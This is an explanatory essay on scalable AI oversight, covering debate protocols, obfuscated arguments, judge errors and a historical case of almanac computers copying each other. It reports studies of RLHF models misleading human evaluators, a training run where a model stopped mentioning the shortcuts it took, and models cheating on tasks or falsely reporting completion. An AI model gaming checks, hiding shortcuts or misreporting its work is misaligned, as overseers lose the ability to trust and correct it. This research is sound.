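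Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all such problems. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a fixed rule, but human judges can misread a statement or prefer the better speaker.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that experiments must show whether this is true in each setting.

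Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters could see the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small program. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The gains were large, but the debaters could not lie about what a pixel looked like. Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless if nobody can check the evidence. For example, two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if they never show the coin.

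### Debates between people

A team at OpenAI tested the game with people in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The team wanted non-expert judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

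The first debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In the theory, Bob can always force Alice to defend her weakest point, but dishonest debaters often escaped by ignoring awkward questions, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones.

The team therefore made the debaters list their claims and choose one objection to pursue in the next round. Dishonest debaters then made claims that could mean two things and later chose whichever meaning suited them.

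Cross-examination helped with this. Bob can question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim, before she knew which part of her argument he would attack. If the copy's answer contradicts what Alice says now, he can show both to the judge. People can approximate this by debating in teams of two. It is easy with an AI system, because the questioner can rerun the model without the later messages.

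These rules solved several problems but left one that the team could not fix.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a false step that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, but this doesn't help if the rules require pointing to the mistake.

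Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which nobody knew how to factor. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors except 1 and itself. She picks a number *X* and argues as follows:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- It has no prime factor of *X* or above.
- It therefore has no prime factors at all.

Bob knows that she is wrong, because some tests show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. One such test uses the fact that if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5.

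But Bob cannot tell which of Alice's first two statements is false. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he had a factor. When he guesses, she splits that range in two, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up at a small range that really contains no factors, and the judge will decide for Alice.

In the earlier debate about 168 primes, Bob could always choose the right half because he could count the primes in it. Refereed delegation works for a similar reason. The honest machine has carried out every step itself, so it can report a true total for any step the referee asks about. But in an obfuscated argument, the honest debater reached the answer a different way and has never worked through the dishonest debater's steps.

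Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge for long. Bob could explain that checking a proof of his test is much easier than searching for factors, so failing to find a mistake in his argument is stronger evidence that it is sound than failing to find one in hers. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying.

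Their recipe starts from an answer that may be false. The debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also be strong enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends that claim in the same way and keeps repeating the step. Before long, the argument either rests on something true or contains several useful falsehoods, and the debater doesn't need to know where they are.

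Honest arguments were long too, so the judge could not distrust an argument just because it was long. One honest argument had about 30 claims before the debaters had expanded half of it. Once an argument was broken down to its smallest claims, the two sides might differ only over whether a claim was almost certain or 96 per cent likely, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure to decide correctly.

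Checking steps at random does not help the judge much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, the judge has to check 950 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search, or would still hold if a few of its steps were wrong. They thought that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

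### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, exclude any with clear flaws and combine the rest. Alice follows these instructions and records every decision, including her reason for each exclusion. Bob can look through the whole record, while the judge might see only one study.

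If human judgements are always consistent, the judge needs to make only a fixed number of them, however long the record is. The honest side does not need to do much more work than solving the problem takes. It can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, because every false step is in the record, where the honest side can find it.

Real judges disagree with each other, so another version uses probabilities. Alice might say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the organisers ask a sample of people and check whether the proportion who find one is close enough to three quarters.

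Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if every judgement's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by no more than about *K* points. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*², not with the length of the record.

The number of samples does not grow, but it can still be very large. With *K* equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Mathematicians often choose such figures to simplify a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem does not establish how few. The theorem also guarantees only that the right side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the debate about 100 times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 98 per cent.

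The main limitation is that the steps must be written down. Comrie could write down the steps Mr Doaken followed to calculate the moon's transits, although it took a lot of work. A physicist who senses from years of experience that an answer is wrong may have no steps to write down. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can be justifiably confident in far more answers than they can explain to a layperson step by step.

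Even if the steps exist, there may be too many of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that learned shortcuts in training. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full record has a million steps. If Alice writes only her own 1,000 steps and expands the one Bob chooses, the total falls to 2,000. But this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob has to know which of her steps is false before she has explained any of them.

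One possible remedy is for Bob to give Alice a similar problem whose answer he already knows. For example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the result. If she can't, the judge has reason to doubt her claim that some other large number has no factors. This works for some kinds of problem but not others.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob admit that he doesn't know where the mistake is. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates, says whether it is too high or too low, and defends that smaller claim in the next round. She scores only if she is right about the direction of his error.

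Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate was only ten percentage points too low. She can't tell which claim he is badly wrong about, so she gains little by hiding the mistake.

Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers, not just for each claim separately. He can therefore say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, which makes the main claim false, without saying which one. This partly addresses the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe of combining uncertain pieces, at least within a single split. But the bound on Bob's work grows quickly with the number of claims. For ten claims, which have 1,024 combinations, the bound includes a factor of 2³⁰, or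 about a billion. For 20 claims, the factor would be about a billion billion. Alice therefore has to split her argument into only a few pieces at a time.

The paper proves that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average score with computing power comparable to hers, even if her argument is obfuscated. It also proves that an honest Alice can win, but only if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is stable.

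An argument is stable if small doubts about its pieces cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If ten of those 40 are wrong, there is no longer a majority in favour. It therefore takes a one-in-four chance of error in each favourable study to overturn the conclusion for certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this sensitivity to error with a number, ρ, which is 4 here. If each piece has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε.

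If a conclusion needs all ten of its pieces to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1 per cent doubt about each piece can add up to a 10 per cent doubt about the conclusion. The method takes less work than writing out the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of pieces in each split, so it is little use for arguments of this kind, such as mathematical proofs, though a program such as Lean can check those.

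The score the theorem guarantees an honest Alice also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of the argument. With ρ at 4 and ten levels below the main claim, the guaranteed score is about one four-millionth of the largest reward in a single round. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect in training.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the judge will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since the judge can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. Rejecting a true claim could still do harm if the claim were a warning.

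The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

### Doing without the second debater

All these forms of debate need an honest opponent who is good enough to find mistakes or estimate where they are. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can count on having one, and they present protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge.

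No such method can work for every task. If the final answer depends on a million human judgements and one wrong judgement would change it, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the task is robust, meaning the answer stays the same even if a small proportion of the judgements are wrong.

The AI first commits to a full list of judgements by sending a fingerprint of it, then proves cryptographically that its answer follows from the list. The judge checks some entries at random. Suppose the answer stays correct even if 1 per cent of the entries are wrong. A list that leads to a wrong answer must then contain more errors than that, and 200 random checks will miss them all at most 13 per cent of the time. With 500 checks, the figure is below 1 per cent. These figures hold whether the list has 10,000 entries or a billion.

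This is the same random check that failed when only one of 1,000 steps was false. It works here because a false conclusion requires many false steps.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and accepting the majority answer. That would help with careless mistakes, but not with questions that mislead most people, including the judge.

A second protocol needs only one check. It applies when a formula called a low-degree polynomial gives the answer to every question that comes up. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different low-degree polynomials match at only a limited number of points, so if the AI has used the wrong one, a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal it. Mathematicians can turn any database into such a polynomial, so the protocol could show that an AI had used a database correctly, but nobody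 has found one for human judgement.

Both protocols require the judge to have a description of the task as a series of steps, even if the steps are too many for the judge to carry out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about "tasks that we don't know how to do". Deciding which transport system a city should build is still one of these. Chen and colleagues also leave it to later experiments to find which real tasks are robust enough.

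### When the judge makes mistakes

The proofs about debate treat human judgement as the standard of what is correct, but a judge may sometimes be wrong by that standard. A dishonest debater who has learned which steps people misjudge can put the false step there. A judge who errs on only one step in 1,000 may then err on the single step they check, which would rarely happen if mistakes fell at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate could cope with a judge who is wrong about some set of questions.

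*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes the judge's mistakes in its calculations. The judge makes a series of small checks on one AI system's claim, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

Suppose each check would miss a false claim half the time, and the judge also carries out 2 per cent of the checks wrongly. A false claim then passes each check at most 52 per cent of the time, and a true one passes 98 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, the results are:

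| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give the judge more chances to reject a true one. People also tire, so later checks may be less reliable. Splitting the work is worthwhile only if each piece is easier than the whole task by enough to offset these problems. Zhang and colleagues give an example based on multiplying matrices, in which five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. They assumed how hard each task is rather than measuring it in people.

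### Debate against a single adviser

Experiments on debate have mostly used models as the debaters, and often as the judges too. Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser hid relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring up.

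This is good evidence that an opponent helps against a dishonest adviser. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because half of these advisers had to argue for a wrong answer, and an adviser who is usually right would be harder to improve on. A debate, by contrast, always includes someone arguing for the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model defended its answer and another questioned it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two difficult tests of expert knowledge. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. In two other tests, the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. No people took part, so the results do not show how often a human judge would have noticed the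 errors.

Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Overman and Bayati cite, studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on how far the judge lags behind the debaters. The theorems give little guidance on how large this gap can be, because they assume that the judge can decide the last small step correctly however capable the debaters are. If explaining that step takes knowledge the judge lacks, the debaters have to split it again, which makes the argument longer.

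Overman and Bayati tried to manage the gap without debate. In their method, several weaker overseers score each action that a stronger system might take, and also score a cautious default such as doing nothing. The more the two sets of scores differ, the less likely the system is to take the action. In tests on programming tasks, the weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. The method becomes stricter whenever an action turns out badly, so it depends on somebody discovering the bad outcome.

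## Workers who satisfy the check without doing the work

Most of the errors that the *Nautical Almanac*'s comparers looked for were accidents. A tired worker misread a figure or forgot to carry a digit, and the location of the mistake was unrelated to how the comparer would look for it. Other errors are influenced by the check itself. The table-maker raised four entries in Buckingham's conversion table to keep the differences smooth, which hid the fault from anyone who checked by differences.

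In duplicate calculation, two workers can take a simpler shortcut by copying each other's tables. The comparer looks for disagreements and will not find any.

### Two tables that agreed too well

In 1770 Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were supposed to calculate the same month of the *Almanac* separately. The comparer, Malachy Hitchins, discovered that they had been copying each other. Their tables were "much too similar to be true", Croarken writes in an article for the Computer Conservation Society. Maskelyne promptly dismissed them and demanded that they pay for the extra work they had caused Hitchins. Both men lived in London, had the same friends and went to the same coffee house, so Maskelyne afterwards tried to pair people who lived far apart.

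Correct tables would also agree, so Hitchins needed some idea of how much agreement was normal before he could suspect copying. Suppose a month has 1,000 entries and each worker gets one in 100 wrong. Two people working separately should disagree about 20 times. The chance that they never disagree is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. A comparer has to know how often people make mistakes to find complete agreement suspicious, because one who only corrects disagreements would pass the copied tables as perfect.

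Similarity between two tables is weaker evidence of copying when both are mostly right, and it doesn't show who copied whom. A blog post from Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) describes a 1774 article by "A Sea Officer", who noticed that parts of the *Almanac* matched the French *Connaissance des Temps* and concluded that the British had copied. The blog's author thinks the French copied the British. If so, Maskelyne's yearly comparison with the French tables was a weaker check than it seemed, because some of the French figures were his own.

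Croarken gives no motive for Keach and Robbins, but they probably wanted to save labour. Maskelyne paid by the piece, and a month of tables took at least three weeks to compute, so two people who split the work and copied each other's results could each collect full pay for doing half. Disguising the copying would have used up some of the time they saved.

In the 1770s, distance made it harder for human computers to collude. They still wrote to each other, but a letter between London and Cambridge took three days. Separating two computers also made their work largely independent, because they had learned arithmetic from different teachers and made their own mistakes, though they still shared reference books.

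Maskelyne's decision to dismiss the two men also mattered. If he had kept them on and fined them whenever Hitchins caught them, they might have learned to copy more carefully. Training an AI system with penalties can have that effect, because the penalized system stays in use and changes in response.

### How training changes the mix of errors

Suppose a reviewer of AI-written reports catches 90 per cent of misquotations, which are easy to check against the source, but only 10 per cent of omissions, because nothing on the page shows that evidence is missing.

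Take 100 questions that the system cannot yet answer correctly. At first, half of its reports contain a misquotation and half an omission. The reviewer approves 5 of the misquoting reports and 45 of those with omissions. Training makes answers like the approved ones more common. If each error's share of the next 100 reports equals its share of the approvals, the results are:

| Rounds of training | Reports with misquotations | Reports with omissions | Approved | Correct |
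|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 82 | 0 |
| 2 | about 1 | about 99 | 89 | 0 |

An omission is nine times as likely as a misquotation to pass review, so each round multiplies the ratio of omissions to misquotations by nine. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but now catches 11 per cent of the errors instead of 50 per cent. Anyone judging by the approval rate would think the system had improved greatly.

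Training works better on questions the system sometimes gets right. If the reviewer approves every correct report, one round makes misquotations ten times rarer relative to correct reports. The same reduction takes about 22 rounds for omissions, because the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the reports that contain them.

This slow improvement depends on the reviewer approving correct reports more often than reports with omissions. If the reviewer mistakenly rejects 15 per cent of correct reports, their pass rate falls to 85 per cent, below that of reports with omissions. Each round of training then increases the share of reports with omissions, which makes the system worse.

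Real training does not follow this simple rule exactly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same effect in AI-written safety research, where the mistakes that remain will be those reviewers are least likely to notice. They also cite tests of two 2026 models on tasks where honest success was difficult or impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing its task in 29 per cent of samples. They note that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but worry that this will change as the tasks become harder to check.

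### People who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on people's ratings. In practice, a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies the reward.

One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer. The researchers trained one model using ratings of similar arguments and another using the general preferences of chatbot users. The other task was to write programs, with a reward for passing two very simple tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

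The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. On questions that the model got wrong both times, they approved these proportions of the wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
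|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. With the model trained on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers, which is worse than chance.

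The evaluators were not being careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after its training. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correct answers as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

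The models were small and are now long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The evaluators also had only a few minutes, and more time might have helped them. However, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top rating. On a set of shopping conversations, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to give a false impression.

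### Judges who have already seen the answer

An overseer may also accept a wrong answer even when no AI has been trained to make it more convincing. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

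The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and the participants on about 74 per cent. They could have done as well by accepting every answer without research. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer on all but three of the questions.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. That would be a problem for any method that splits an answer into pieces, because most pieces of a wrong answer may be true.

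Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and a wrong answer contains exactly one false claim. A judge who checks three claims at random will find nothing wrong with 70 per cent of the wrong answers. If the judge was initially 75 per cent confident that an answer was right, finding three true claims should raise that confidence to only 81 per cent, and finding the false claim should reduce it to zero. A judge who weighed the results correctly would therefore average about 57 per cent confidence in wrong answers. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so the chance of checking only true claims does not explain the result.

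A judge who reads the model's answer before doing any research is a little like a human computer who has seen a partner's table. The obvious solution is to hide the answer until the judge has reached one independently. Ten other participants researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73 per cent, no better than the 106 people who had seen the answers, though two of them scored higher than everyone in that group. Ten people are too few to show whether hiding the answers helps.

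It may also be impossible to hide what the AI would say. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone judging whether an AI system is trustworthy can guess its answer, and may already expect a highly capable system to be reliable.

### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. Training can spoil this check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October, describes a training run in which a penalty for earning the reward without doing the task properly was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

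The model mentioned shortcuts much less often, but it still took some. It failed to mention 11.2 per cent of the shortcuts it took at the start and 36.4 per cent by the end.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who only counted the words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

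In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the decline. But both pieces of evidence are limited, because the original run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

These figures could arise without any intent by the model to deceive, because training penalized reasoning that mentioned a shortcut and so made omitting it more common. Keach and Robbins had to decide to copy, but training can produce a similar result without such a decision.

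### Copies that cannot live apart

Maskelyne could make two people's work more independent by stopping them from talking. An overseer can likewise prevent two copies of a model from exchanging messages. But the copies have the same training, so if that training favoured a particular kind of omission, both will tend to make it and can agree on a wrong answer without any contact.

Comparing their answers would not reveal the problem the way it revealed the copying in 1770. Hitchins could expect two people working separately to disagree a normal number of times, but two honest runs of a model may agree on nearly everything, so close agreement is no sign that anything is wrong.

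An overseer could use models from different developers, but Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that these also share many mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that systems trained with the same reward model, which predicts people's ratings, inherit its biases. Two developers who train on ratings from people with similar weaknesses could therefore produce systems with similar faults, even if they share no code. The closest equivalent of Maskelyne's remedy would be to train the systems on the verdicts of judges who miss different things.

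### Fresh checkers

A new checker helps only if they notice what the old one missed. In Wen and colleagues' study, the models misled people more often after training, even though those people had not supplied the ratings used in it.

In the example of the AI-written reports, 99 of the 100 reports contain omissions after two rounds of training. A new reviewer with the same weaknesses would catch 11 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of omissions and 10 per cent of misquotations would catch 89.

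If both of these reviewers had to approve a report during training, either kind of error would pass only 9 per cent of the time. But if the reviewers judge independently, an error that each misses 90 per cent of the time would pass both 81 per cent of the time, and training would favour it. Relatedly, Apollo Research's framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward for its own sake. Adding checkers to the training therefore leaves a smaller set of errors, but they are harder to find.

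### Audits by a stronger judge

Expert judges with plenty of time are too expensive to review everything, but they can check a random sample. Wen and colleagues trained models on correct answers, and the results show how much a very good judge can help. But that judge assessed every answer, so the results do not show how well occasional audits would work.

Suppose the ordinary reviewer always misses a particular error, and a stronger judge audits one approved answer in 100 and always finds it. The error is rewarded 99 times for each time the judge catches it. Training will discourage the error only if the penalty for one failed audit is larger than the total reward for 99 approvals.

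Maskelyne's penalty cost Keach and Robbins all their future income from the *Almanac*. People can respond to the threat of such a loss before it happens, but AI training works mostly through penalties that have occurred, and rare audits provide few of them.

Random audits can also show roughly how many errors get through, but only if the auditor can recognise them. Wen and colleagues doubt that developers would discover the problem by checking a few examples, since developers can be misled too.

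### Rewards for finding faults

Paying judges to be accurate is not enough to prevent these mistakes. Judges still made them when Wen and colleagues paid their readers twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and when Recchia and colleagues offered their bonus.

Another approach is to reward somebody for arguing against the answer, as debate does. In a separate experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants a model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. These participants were more accurate than the other half when the model's own answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. Overall, they scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

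Asking the model how to check its own answer was less successful. In the study of 106 freelancers, half received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for this purpose. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to help, and the freelancers who received them were no more accurate than the rest.

Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method gave human judges an advantage over a modern leading model that argued for the answer it chose. This comparison is harder than the one in earlier experiments where the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

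A critic can also learn to satisfy the judge, because training that rewards it for objections the judge accepts will favour convincing objections, whether or not they are right. An opponent can reply to a bad objection, but if the argument is obfuscated, the reply may not expose the flaw. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested most methods for helping evaluators, including splitting tasks, without checking how well they worked on errors that mislead people.

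### Checks kept out of training

In Google's comparable run, when the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, the reasoning kept revealing shortcuts at about the same rate. This supports keeping some checks separate from the reward. Weaker overseers can use such evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4o could detect cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than looking only at its actions and answers.

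A check can fail even if it was kept out of training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Others had found the detector almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than chance on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained, although that training had never used the detector.

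Developers can also weaken a separate check by using it to choose between models. Suppose the check passes a faulty model 10 per cent of the time, and a developer keeps training new versions until one passes. If every version is faulty and the results are independent, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The developer would then probably release a faulty model, even though the check never affected the reward during training.
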